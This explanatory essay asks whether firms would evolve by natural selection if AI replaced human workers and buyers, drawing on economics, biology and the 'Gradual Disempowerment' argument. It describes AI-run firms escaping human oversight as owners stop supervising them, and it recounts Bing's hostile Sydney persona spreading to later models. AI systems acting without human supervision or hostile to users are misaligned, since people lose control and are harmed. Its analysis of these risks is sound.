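# Could Darwinian selection arise in firms and institutions once people lose their purchasing power?

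## What would count as Darwinian selection, and what do human buyers select today?

Darwinian selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass their traits on to copies or offspring, and multiply at different rates because of those traits. Biologists developed the idea for organisms, and since the 1950s psychologists, philosophers and economists have also tried applying it to theories, technologies, legal systems and firms. Firms are an awkward case because they have no parents in the ordinary sense and can last anywhere from months to centuries. But a firm survives only as long as someone pays for what it makes, and most supply chains end with a human buyer.

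If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose most of their wages, and therefore much of their influence over which firms prosper. Would firms and other institutions then start to evolve as organisms do? And what sort of firm would do best?

### How consumer spending filters firms

A café's customers pay for its rent, wages and beans. If any money is left, the owner can take it out or leave it in the business as retained earnings (profit that a firm reinvests), perhaps to open a second café. If customers stay away, the café cannot pay its suppliers and closes. Customers also affect firms they never deal with, because the orders that coffee roasters and makers of roasting machines receive rise and fall with cafés' sales.

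Purchasing power is what a person can buy with their income and wealth, and it gives them influence over what firms produce. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the modern economy as one in which people mostly make things for other people. They put US consumer spending at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) and the share of GDP that pays for labour at around 60%. The two figures are linked because most people rely on their earnings to spend, and firms hire workers to meet the demand that this spending creates.

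The first figure has barely moved. US consumers spent about $20.96 trillion in 2025, or 68% of the $30.76 trillion GDP, according to *Personal Consumption Expenditures* and *Gross Domestic Product*, two series in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Journalists often round this share up; the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer spending lifted economy 4.4% in third quarter, fastest in two years* (2026) gives 70%. The October 2026 update of FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* shows spending at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, about 6% more than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation.

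Labour's share has moved further. Kulveit and colleagues took their 60% from FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, which now runs to 2023. The share was 62.8% in 1950, peaked at 64.9% in 1970 and fell to 56.8% in 2023. "Around 60%" is still a fair description of the whole period, but 2022 and 2023 are the two lowest years in it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a more recent but narrower quarterly series, which measures the percentage of output that accrues to workers in businesses outside farming (BLS, 2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that this share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The two series cover different parts of the economy, so the gap between 60% and 53% is not a fall of seven points.

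These numbers do not show that the filter is already failing. Much of the decline in the longer series came well before modern AI, between 2001 and 2010, when labour's share fell from 64.0% to 58.6%. Consumers also spend more than workers earn, because they draw on dividends, interest, pensions, public benefits and borrowing. Labour's share can therefore fall for a long time without consumer spending falling, provided people receive money in some other way, though it then matters a great deal who receives it.

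### Whose money does the filtering?

In a market each dollar counts the same, so a household that spends ten times as much as its neighbour has ten times the influence on what firms make. Estimates of how unequal this influence is today differ. Horwich (2026) reviewed them for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Journalists call an economy "K-shaped" when the rich pull away from everyone else.) The credit-rating firm Moody's attributes more than 45% of US spending to the tenth of households with the highest incomes, and 23% to the bottom 60%. The government's household survey attributes 23% to the top tenth in 2024.

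The gap comes mostly from differences in method. Moody's analysts estimate from financial data how much each income group saves, and count the rest of the group's disposable income as spending. The government asks households directly what they spend, but its survey now captures less than 60% of the spending in the national accounts and leaves out items such as employer-paid health care. A government prototype that adjusts the survey to match the national accounts puts the top tenth's share of spending at 25.7% in 2023, compared with 26.3% in 2000.

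Even on the low estimates, richer households spend much more than others. An average household in the top tenth spends roughly four times as much as one in the bottom half on the survey's numbers, and about twelve times as much as one in the bottom 60% on Moody's. It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) cites the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, which finds that the wealthiest households' share of purchases has stayed at roughly 40% for 25 years. The same article reports that since 2023 the real net worth of the top 1% has risen by more than 25%, and that of the middle 40% of households by less than 10%. Horwich adds that all these measures rank households by income. Billionaires, who can borrow against their holdings and spend without much income, hardly appear in surveys.

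Human buyers already have unequal influence over what gets selected, and falling wages would make that influence more unequal before making human buyers unimportant. People who own shares, land or data centres would keep their purchasing power longer than people who have only their labour to sell. Figures reported in the Los Angeles Times give an early picture of this. The US economy grew at a 4.4% annual rate in the third quarter of 2025, helped by AI investment and spending by wealthier families, while employers had added only 28,000 jobs a month since March.

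### What buyers reward, and what they miss

Customers reward what they can notice and pay for, such as price, taste or convenience. They do much less about harm that falls on strangers, or about defects that show up years later. Kulveit and colleagues concede this, noting that markets contain no built-in ethical prohibitions and that paying customers still sustain human trafficking. They claim only that the economy satisfies human wants fairly well on the whole, and that it does so because it needs people.

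A firm also needs people to work for it, and they can strike, join a union or look for a job in an industry they respect. Kulveit and colleagues expect these checks to weaken along with those from consumers, since a harmful industry could staff itself with competent AI systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is more critical of today's institutions. He argues that they quite often serve people badly, and that they have been able to do so because modern economies produce a large surplus to waste.

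### Losing a share and losing a living

*Gradual Disempowerment* is the fullest statement of the worry that people could lose this influence without any revolt by machines. It argues that people keep large systems roughly in line with their wishes partly through deliberate acts, like voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human work and thought. The effect of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy, a culture or a state without it. If AI replaces people in most roles, both kinds of influence weaken. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others. For example, firms with growing revenues lobby for laws that favour them, and states that tax AI profits have less reason to look after citizens.

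Kulveit and colleagues expect ordinary business incentives to drive the shift from people to AI. A company that insists on close human supervision will decide more slowly than its rivals. Investors prefer firms that can expand without hiring. Employing people brings minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for AI systems. Firms and workers who foresee automation also stop investing in human skills, which makes automation happen sooner.

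This outcome could be mild or harsh. In the milder form, **relative disempowerment**, people lose their share of economic influence but stay well off. Suppose that human spending doubles from $20 trillion to $40 trillion while total output grows from $30 trillion to $400 trillion. People can buy twice as much, but their share of the economy has fallen from two thirds to a tenth, and firms work mostly on orders from other buyers. Income from capital, public redistribution or a basic income could each sustain this situation. Businesses that sell to people, such as cafés, would still have to satisfy them, but the other nine tenths of the economy would not.

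In **absolute disempowerment**, people lose the means to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing more expensive even in a booming economy. Producers might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Some goods, such as entertainment, could still be plentiful because they need little land and the thinking they require would be cheap.

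Mowshowitz restates the thesis as a contest in which, at every level, those who hand more decisions to AI systems beat those who hand over fewer, and each handover leaves people with less control. He stresses that this can happen even if the AI systems are obedient, understand their instructions perfectly and do not collude with one another. He adds an assumption that he finds missing from the paper, that owners will increasingly let their systems run unsupervised because supervision costs too much. He thinks the economist Tyler Cowen, in his reply to the paper, wrongly assumed that people will own all AI systems and therefore control them.

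Whether a contest in which the reluctant lose is Darwinian depends on where the next generation of firms gets its habits, which neither text spells out.

### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the standard conditions for Darwinian selection in a 1970 essay on the units of selection. Members of a population must have different traits, those traits must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits. Lewontin pointed out that these conditions don't require genes or any other particular mechanism of inheritance, so molecules, cells or whole groups could in principle meet them. By the same reasoning, firms could too.

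People who talk about survival of the fittest in business most often forget the third condition, heredity. Suppose a recession closes the most indebted restaurants in a town, so average debt falls. If the founders of next year's restaurants borrow without regard to who survived, the newcomers will be as indebted as the old restaurants were. This is sorting, in which some members survive, others disappear, and nothing accumulates over generations. Now suppose that founders copy the survivors, each with small changes. The new restaurants start from a lower level of debt, the next recession closes the most indebted of them, and after some rounds the town may have restaurants more cautious than any that existed at the beginning. Sorting without heredity can't build up changes in this way because it only removes some of the restaurants that already exist.

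Sorting alone could produce the displacement that Kulveit and colleagues and Mowshowitz describe. If firms differ in how much they delegate to AI, and those that delegate little go bankrupt, most of the remaining firms will be heavy delegators, even if no firm copies another. Heredity is necessary for the stronger claim that firms would keep changing, step by step, in a direction that no owner or manager had chosen.

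### The Price equation, with an example

There is an exact way to separate the part of a change that comes from differences in growth from the part that comes from imperfect copying. The Price equation, after the theorist George Price, applies to the average of any trait in any population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a few lines. Let z be the value of the trait in a given type of firm, f the factor by which that type multiplies in one period, and f̄ the average of f over the population. Let s be the type's share of the population after this growth, and z′ the average trait among its offspring. Then:

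**change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ s (z′ − z)**

The first term is a covariance that measures selection, and it is positive if firms with more of the trait grow faster than average. The second term adds up the differences between offspring and parents to measure what inheritance loses or distorts. Harris derives these terms by writing the new average as the sum of s times z′, subtracting the old average, and splitting the result into a part in which only the shares change and a part in which only the traits change. The first part equals the covariance because a type's new share is its old share times f/f̄.

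In a hypothetical population of 100 firms, each one unit in size, half cut corners (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0). Cutting corners saves money that the firm reinvests, so the corner-cutters grow by a factor of 1.2 while the others stay the same size. After one period, the corner-cutters make up 60 of the 110 units. If every new unit behaves as its parent did, the average of z rises from 0.50 to about 0.545. The selection term is +0.045 and the inheritance term is zero.

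If heredity is poor, perhaps because new managers bring their own habits, new units might inherit only a fifth of the difference between their parent's score and the original average of 0.5. The offspring of corner-cutters would score 0.6 and those of the other firms 0.4. Selection still adds 0.045, but imperfect inheritance takes away 0.036, so the average rises only to about 0.509.

The difference is clearer after a second period. Extending the example that far requires one more assumption, that growth is linear in the trait, so a firm halfway between the two types grows by 1.1.

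| Heredity | Selection term, first period | Inheritance term, first period | Average after one period | Average after two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | +0.045 | 0 | 0.545 | 0.590 |
| One fifth | +0.045 | −0.036 | 0.509 | 0.502 |
| None (sorting) | +0.045 | −0.045 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With perfect copying the gains compound, and after ten periods about 86% of the population cuts corners. With one-fifth heredity the average falls in the second period, because the offspring vary so little that selection has little effect, and most of the earlier gain is lost. A steady supply of new variation would keep the average only somewhat above 0.5. Corner-cutters have the same advantage in the first period in all three rows.

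The equation is an accounting identity that holds for any population. It doesn't explain why corner-cutters grow faster or predict whether they will do so next year. It does imply that if the trait is the growth factor itself and copying is perfect, the average growth factor rises by its variance divided by its mean. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem in biology. In the example, average growth rises from 1.10 to about 1.109, and customers get worse service because corner-cutters make up more of the population.

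Harris also shows that this steady improvement can fail when copying is imperfect, because a lineage's growth then depends on how well its flawed copies do as well as the original. Biologists call one result "survival of the flattest". A type on a low, broad fitness peak can beat one on a high, narrow peak, because copying errors reduce the fitness of the second type's descendants much more. In Harris's formula for a trait that varies along one dimension, a type with a maximum growth factor of 1.2 has a long-run factor of only about 0.74 if copying errors are as wide as its peak. A type with a maximum of 1.0 has a long-run factor of about 0.95 if its peak is ten times as wide as the errors. In business, a mediocre practice that still works when copied carelessly may likewise spread further than an excellent one that works only when every detail is right.

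### Populations can be more or less Darwinian

If heredity comes in degrees, so does Darwinian selection. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith developed this idea in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He accepted something like Lewontin's conditions as a minimum, but observed that many populations meet them without evolving in any interesting way. He therefore proposed placing populations on several scales. Two of these are how faithful heredity is and how much members vary. A third is whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success, which lets a lineage improve by steps. The others are how far one member's gain comes at another's expense, and how far members succeed because of their own traits rather than their location.

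Bacteria in a flask score high on nearly all of these, and Godfrey-Smith calls such cases paradigm Darwinian populations. Marginal cases, at the other end, only just qualify. A café that thrives because a railway station opened next door illustrates the last scale. It grows quickly, but it cannot pass this advantage on to a branch in another town. Much business success may be of this kind.

The scheme lets us ask how high firms sit on each scale and what would move them higher, which is more tractable than a yes-or-no question. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have since used the same scheme to judge AI systems. Economists have studied how faithfully present-day firms pass on their traits.

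### What might evolve: firms, routines or AI systems

Whole firms are the most obvious candidates for Darwinian selection. They vary, and they grow at very different rates. Their offspring are harder to identify. A firm can open branches, sell franchises, spin off a subsidiary or simply get bigger, and one may count a firm that doubles in size as two. A branch inherits its parent's brand and handbook but may inherit little of what made the parent good.

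Evolutionary economists have usually studied firms' routines, which they treat as the counterpart of genes. A routine is an organisation's repeated way of doing something, such as setting prices, approving loans or handling complaints. Routines spread when employees change jobs, when consultants sell the same advice to several clients, or when managers imitate competitors. They can spread even if the firms using them fail. For example, a method of booking revenue early might spread through an industry while it ruins one company after another.

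AI systems are the newest candidates. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a firm can replicate an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training and cannot be copied. An automated firm (one in which AI does the work and makes most of the decisions) could put a copy of its decision-maker in charge of a new branch, which would remove one of the main reasons why branches differ from their parents. AI systems depend on people or other software to copy them, but this does not rule out evolution. Viruses cannot copy themselves either, and Godfrey-Smith calls such cases scaffolded reproduction.

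Traits can also pass between AI systems without anyone copying the system. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat developed a persona called Sydney that was emotionally volatile and at times hostile. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the case is an example of inheritance that no developer planned.

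Selection can act on all three at once, and in different directions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an idea or custom that badly damages its followers tends to die out with them. This has limited how harmful a custom could become. A routine that ruins its customers and workers faces a similar limit today because the firm that carries it needs both, but that limit would disappear if the firm no longer needed them.

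### Whether selection happens, and what it rewards

It is easy to confuse the question of whether firms, routines or AI systems meet the conditions for selection, and how fully, with the question of which traits selection would favour if they did. Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors separates the two mathematically, with one quantity for the kind of successor each system produces and another for how much computing power people allocate to each system's line. In the Price equation, the first question is largely about the inheritance term and the amount of variation, while the second is about the sign of the covariance.

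Buyers can change the direction of selection without changing heredity. Suppose that customers find out about the corner-cutting and take some of their business elsewhere, so that the corner-cutting firms shrink by 10% each period while the others hold steady. With the same perfect copying as before, the corner-cutters' share now falls from 50% to about 47% in one period and keeps falling.

Faithful copying is therefore not dangerous in itself. Automated firms that depended on sales to people and copied their best branches exactly would spread good service faster than human managers can. A loss of purchasing power would not by itself make firms evolve. If people had little to spend and firms still copied one another as loosely as in the one-fifth case, production might well move away from what people want, but no trait would build up over the generations. Owners' plans, government orders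 and luck would determine most of what firms did.

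## Do firms evolve by natural selection today?

Economics textbooks usually assume that firms maximise profit. By the 1940s, critics were attacking this theory because few managers know enough to do that. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered them with an analogy from biology. He argued that economists could predict a good deal about an industry even if nobody in it knew how to maximise profit.

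### Survival without foresight

Each option open to a manager has a range of possible results, and these ranges overlap. An investment with a higher average return may also carry a greater risk of ruin, so a manager can't choose between investments simply by aiming to maximise profit. Alchian therefore looked at results rather than intentions. Firms that make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and firms that make losses disappear. The profit need not be the largest possible, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, he came to see uncertainty as fundamental through military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank.

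In Alchian's best-known illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller had any foresight. If the petrol stations are moved to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no driver changes route. Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says in a survey that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per machine now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the industry on average uses less labour per machine.

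Both examples are sorting, because nobody copies anyone else. Alchian added heredity later in his argument. Managers who can't calculate the best course imitate firms that seem to be doing well, and over time these imitations become conventions, such as standard markups or accepted accounting ratios. Some managers imitate badly and happen to find something better, which others then copy. He named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. In this scheme, traits pass mostly between existing firms, so a firm can pass them on without having offspring.

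Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used selection to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximise profits. He argued that whatever drives a firm's decisions, whether "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", the firm gains resources when its behaviour happens to match rational profit-maximising and loses them when it does not. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profits. This is a much stronger claim than Alchian's, who expected survivors to be better than their rivals but doubted that they would come close to the best possible.

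Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined what would have to be true for Friedman's argument to work. Selection can spread a way of doing business only if firms stick to it. If a bakery sets its prices at random, it may hit on good ones this year, earn well and open a second shop. But next year it draws new prices for both shops, so its growth doesn't spread the good prices. Rivals can't copy a success either if even the successful firm doesn't know what caused it. And where competition is weak, poorly performing firms may last very long.

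Winter and Richard Nelson's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) later treated routines as the stable, inherited part of a firm. Employees remember routines mainly by repeating them, so a routine can outlast the people who started it. In the book's models, firms keep their routines while profits are satisfactory. When profits fall, they search for new ones through research or by copying rivals. Profitable firms also expand, so their routines come to govern more of the industry's output. Routines differ from genes in that a firm can replace them during its lifetime.

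The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman saw organisations as even more resistant to change. In organisational ecology, the field they founded in the 1970s, organisations of one type form a population and compete for limited resources such as customers and staff. They thought that most organisations find it hard to change their basic structure because of past investments, internal politics and outsiders' expectations. In their view, an industry therefore changes mainly when old kinds of organisation close and new kinds open.

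That process can be slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, describes models by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competing organisations take a very long time to settle into a steady state. In many runs, a weaker strategy that became established early was never displaced. At any given time, an industry may therefore contain many weaker firms that selection would eventually remove, and some that it never would.

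### Yudkowsky's case against

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues that companies do not evolve in any strong sense, though he accepts that they compete, sometimes spin off new companies and sometimes die. He objects to the view that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure, and asks how much pressure they produce.

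The effects of selection accumulate only for as long as descendants resemble their ancestors. Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied when the company sets up an offshoot. If each new company keeps half of what made its parent different from the industry average, only a sixteenth of the original difference remains after four generations, and any selection that took place before then has left little trace. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation.

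Companies have also had little time to evolve. In Yudkowsky's calculation, a gene with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a whole population, and takes 768 generations if it does. A complex organ requires many such genes, each useful only once earlier ones are in place. Even if companies copied themselves exactly, they would have had at most ten generations, by his estimate.

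Bankruptcy makes competent companies more common among those we see, but this is only sorting. Yudkowsky compares it to the night sky, where we are less likely to see stars that burn out quickly, though long-lived stars pass nothing on to new ones.

He then compares how much information people and selection contribute to a company's design. A complex feature, such as its supply chain, might take hundreds of bits to specify. (A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin, and removing half of a population supplies at most one bit about what the rest should be like.) People supply those bits when they design the feature. He estimates that whether the company then goes bankrupt adds only a handful more.

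### Counting the bits

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 25,000 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them. About half of the companies in a cohort were dead after a decade. The methods that also account for companies still alive at the end of the period give half-lives between 10.5 and 12 years.

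British companies disappear at a similar rate. *Corporate Darwinism* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2021) summarises a study by the accounting scholars Geoff Meeks and Geoffrey Whittington of 1,513 companies that were listed in 1948. Only 19 of them were still independent and listed in 2018.

Cutting 1,513 companies down to 19 over seventy years supplies at most about 6.3 bits, so "a handful" is about right. Selection would supply that much only if the traits in question decided every death. In the British study, takeovers accounted for 83% of deaths, and only 89 companies failed outright. In North America, mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1% of deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8%. If only this 8% reflected poor performance, and half of all companies disappeared every ten years, seventy years of failures would supply roughly half a bit.

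The true figure probably lies between the two, because takeovers are hard to classify. A buyer may want a company because it is excellent, or because it is badly run and therefore cheap. Its routines may continue under the new owner or vanish within a year. The threat of a bid can also change a company that survives. In 2018, for example, the British firm Whitbread decided to sell its Costa Coffee chain to fend off a bidder that also planned to sell the chain.

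Daepp and colleagues found that a company's chance of dying in a given year barely depended on its age. This counts against a strong theory of selection. If competition steadily removed badly run companies, and well-run ones stayed well run, older companies would be better run on average and should die less often. A flat death rate fits better with advantages that fade, or with deaths that have little to do with quality. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies enter the data only once they are listed, after many struggling ones have already failed. Several studies that follow businesses from an earlier stage do find higher death rates among the young. Companies that were larger at birth also lived longer.

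The long-lived companies were not clearly fitter than the others. Of the original 1,513 British companies, 19 lasted seventy years, but about 12 would have done so by chance at a survival rate of 50% per decade. Survival was also unusually high just after the Second World War, which would raise the number expected by chance. Eight of the 19 survivors grew more slowly than the economy. Marks & Spencer survived partly as a name, since it sold everyday clothing in 1948 but took 60% of its revenue from food in 2018.

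Alchian warned against inferring skill from a firm's long survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years.

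### Simple traits and copied routines

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against the idea that blind selection could build a complicated company, and weaker against the idea that it could favour simpler changes. A commenter on the essay described self-copying machines with a built-in off switch. If one machine loses the switch, its descendants can take over in one step of selection, without any complex new structure. Cutting corners, borrowing heavily and refusing to hire people are similarly simple traits. A few bits of selection are enough to favour them, and managers can supply the complicated methods for carrying them out.

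Selection still has to spread a trait before the industry changes too much. Suppose that 1% of an industry has a trait that adds 3% a year to relative growth, and that every new branch copies it perfectly. The trait would take about 155 years to spread to half of the industry. With a 20% advantage, like that of the hypothetical corner-cutters in the Price equation example, it would take about 25 years. Few industries keep the same customers and technology for 155 years, but many do for 25.

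Counting generations of companies also leaves out imitation, which is Alchian's counterpart of heredity. Fifty firms can copy a competitor's pricing rule in one year without any of them closing or spinning off new firms. Another commenter raised this point against Yudkowsky, and a reply cited a case where imitation had failed. From the 1930s to the 1980s, statisticians such as W. Edwards Deming urged American manufacturers to adopt statistical quality control, but few did. Firms can copy a practice quickly when it is visible and easy to describe, but one that depends on training and the cooperation of many departments is much harder to copy.

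### Where productivity growth comes from

Firms can also grow or shrink relative to their competitors without going out of business. Economists measure this by splitting an industry's productivity growth into parts. Suppose two bakeries each account for half of the hours worked, and one makes 100 loaves an hour while the other makes 120. The average is 110. Ten years later they make 104 and 126, and the better bakery has 60% of the hours, so the average has risen by 7.2 loaves to 117.2. Improvement within the bakeries accounts for 5 of these loaves, and the shift of work towards the better bakery accounts for 2. The remaining 0.2 arises because the bakery that grew also improved more. With more firms, entry and exit add another part.

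Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, broke down productivity growth in US factories between 1977 and 1987 by source. About half came from improvement within factories and about a quarter from new factories replacing those that closed. The rest came from shifts of output among continuing factories, mainly towards those that were improving. Their later study of retailing in the 1990s, however, found that nearly all growth in labour productivity came from new shops displacing old ones. Many of the new shops were branches of national chains.

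These results show that selection among businesses is large enough to matter, at least where stores can open and close easily. They don't show how much evolution is going on. The calculation records an improvement within a factory in the same way whether the factory copied a better method from a rival or its own engineer invented one, even though only copying reproduces an existing routine. The chains are a more straightforward case because a new branch gets its software, suppliers and handbook from its parent company.

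Market selection also favors plants with strong demand, not just productive ones. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately, such as concrete and bread. Most earlier studies had only sales revenue, which understates the productivity of efficient plants, because they often charge less, and overstates that of plants that can charge more because they have eager customers and no competitor nearby. Foster and colleagues found that both efficiency and demand helped plants survive, and that differences in demand mattered more.

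Some of that demand comes from good service or a good reputation, which a firm may be able to pass on, and some comes from location, such as a café's spot beside a station, which it can't. The result also means that which firms survive today depends in large part on buyers' spending.

Luck weakens the connection further. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Jerker Denrell, Chengwei Liu and Gaël Le Mens in which performance depends on both skill and luck. In the model, when good luck tends to persist from one year to the next and is occasionally extreme, the very best results increasingly come from luck, and selection can then work against the most skilled firms.

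### Do new firms take after old ones?

The closest thing to a family tree of firms comes from two American industries. In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, Klepper (2009) traced the origins of 725 car makers that entered the industry between 1895 and 1966. Where records allowed, he did the same for firms that began making integrated circuits between 1965 and 1987. He called a firm a spin-off if a founder had worked for another firm in the same industry, and treated the main founder's last employer as the parent.

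In both the car and semiconductor industries, the leading firms had more offspring, and their offspring did better. The most prolific parents in the car industry included Olds Motor Works, the first car maker in the Detroit area, and several firms with ties to it. Car makers that began as spin-offs had a 34% lower risk of exit each year than start-ups whose founders lacked experience, and spin-offs around Detroit did better still. For nine spin-offs that came from leading parents and started with the most capital, the risk was 87% lower. In semiconductors, 24 of the 91 spin-offs Klepper could trace, including Intel, came from Fairchild. Spin-offs from top-20 chip firms had an 84% lower yearly risk of exit than other entrants.

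Successful firms tend to produce successful spin-offs, but this doesn't prove that spin-offs inherit their parents' traits. Leading firms may simply attract able people, who would have founded good companies wherever they had worked. Evidence about particular traits is more useful. Fairchild was the leading innovator in monolithic chips, which have all their components on one piece of semiconductor. When they entered the business, 92% of Silicon Valley firms made such chips, against 47% elsewhere, and nearly all the Valley firms descended from Fairchild in some way. But Klepper couldn't directly test whether spin-offs inherited this trait, because almost every spin-off he could identify made monolithic chips, as did its parent. He cites separate work with Jon Kowalski and Francisco Veloso, which found that spin-offs were more likely to make the specific types of chip that their parents made.

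*Knowledge Inheritance, Vertical Integration and Entrant Survival* reports that new firms can also inherit a way of organising production. Among early car makers, a spin-off was more likely to make key inputs itself instead of buying them if its parent did, even after allowing for how specialised the equipment was. The inherited knowledge improved survival only when it gave the new firm a position it could defend in the market, so firms pass on a trait whether or not it helps them.

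The number of offspring a firm has is also a poor measure of its success. Texas Instruments had a larger market share than Fairchild throughout and co-invented the integrated circuit, yet it had far fewer spin-offs. Klepper suggests that Fairchild's culture may have encouraged people to leave, or that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helped. *Spin-offs* (Cabral and Wang, 2010) models employees who leave when they learn either that they are good entrepreneurs or that their employer has poor prospects, so a firm can have spin-offs because it is failing. The model predicts that spin-offs and the death of the parent tend to occur together, especially at unproductive firms, and evidence from the early car industry supports this.

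The most successful spin-offs also didn't just repeat what their parent firms had done. By 1980 four Fairchild spin-offs held 32% of the semiconductor market, while Fairchild held 7% and had never exceeded 13%. Klepper concedes that the spin-offs must have done some things differently, and that a theory of inherited traits doesn't explain what. His theory also misses the role of location. Firms in the Detroit area had spin-offs at about 2.8 times the rate of comparable firms elsewhere.

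*Scaling Production*, a paper for the Business History Conference, argues that several important Detroit firms may not have been spin-offs, and that Klepper relied on firms' survival without counting how many cars each one made. It argues that Detroit was already the leading centre by 1903 and won because several firms there learned by experiment how to manufacture cars. If that is right, the industry owed more to learning within firms and less to descent from earlier firms.

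Even by Klepper's own count, only a minority of car makers descended from existing ones. Of the 714 that entered the industry by 1925, 142 were spin-offs, 224 came from other industries, such as carriages and bicycles, and 348 were start-ups without a parent in the industry. Fewer than one firm in seven ever had a spin-off. Entry also fell sharply, from 82 firms in 1907 to only 15 in all the years from 1923 to 1966. By 1941 nine producers were left, and most further change had to happen inside them.

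### How Darwinian are present-day firms?

Yudkowsky's requirements for complex adaptation are stricter than Lewontin's three conditions, and they are useful for grading firms because a firm can meet most of them to varying degrees.

| Condition | How well present-day firms meet it |
|---|---|
| Variation | Well. Firms in one industry differ widely in methods, size and productivity. |
| Unequal survival and growth | Well. Half of listed companies disappear within about a decade, and market shares shift among the rest. |
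| A lasting link between traits and success | Partly. Efficiency helps, but demand, location, takeovers and luck account for much of the outcome. |
| Heredity | Poorly between separate firms. Better between a chain and its branches, and for routines that are easy to copy. |
| Many generations | Poorly for whole firms, especially in mature industries. Better for routines that spread by imitation. |

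Heredity is the weakest of these conditions. Having few generations limits how complicated an inherited design can become, but a simple trait with a large advantage can take over an industry within a few decades if firms copy it well. If they copy it badly, more generations don't help. Automated firms that could copy their decision-makers exactly would differ from today's firms most in heredity.

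Today's firms are therefore marginal Darwinian populations in Godfrey-Smith's sense. Sorting among them is strong, but heredity is patchy and people design most of the complicated things firms do. Chain businesses come closest to the biological case.

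## Can selection take hold inside a single firm or institution run by AI?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines companies in which AI systems do all the work, including management. He argues that such companies would copy their best parts and improve much faster than human companies, and that selection would also speed up. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how they would work.

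### Copying whole business units

Patel argues that a firm with one excellent AI engineer could run a million copies of it, each with all the skill and unwritten know-how of the original. The firm could also copy groups that work well together. He imagines running a team like the "Traitorous Eight", the engineers who founded Fairchild, on a thousand projects at once. Copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers.

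Patel's account of why this matters comes from *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. Like Yudkowsky, Branwen thinks companies barely evolve because they can't copy themselves. If they could, a few exceptional companies would have copied themselves into every industry long ago. But Branwen expects this to change as companies gradually turn into software.

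In *Gwern*, an interview recorded in August 2024, Patel asked Branwen what selection would act on in firms made up of AI systems. Branwen suggested a package about the size of a department, perhaps with a programmer, a manager, a secretary, and specialists in finance and law. The firm would install this package wherever it needed a new unit, randomly change some of the copies, and keep the version that performed best. It wouldn't need to know why that version worked, which is useful because the way people or models work together is hard to train directly.

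For software, the inheritance term in the Price equation, which measures the average change from original to copy, would be close to zero. A unit's results would still depend on things the firm can't copy, such as its location or a loyal customer. Copies would also diverge once they began storing different experiences, so the firm would have to choose whether to copy a unit as first built or with everything it has since learned.

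Copying between rival firms would be harder. Patel points out that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers but can't get Tesla's driving software or the data behind it without stealing them. If AI labour is cheap for everyone, such software and data become the main thing a firm has to protect. Heredity could then be almost exact inside a firm but remain loose across its industry, which would make the population inside the firm more Darwinian than the population of firms.

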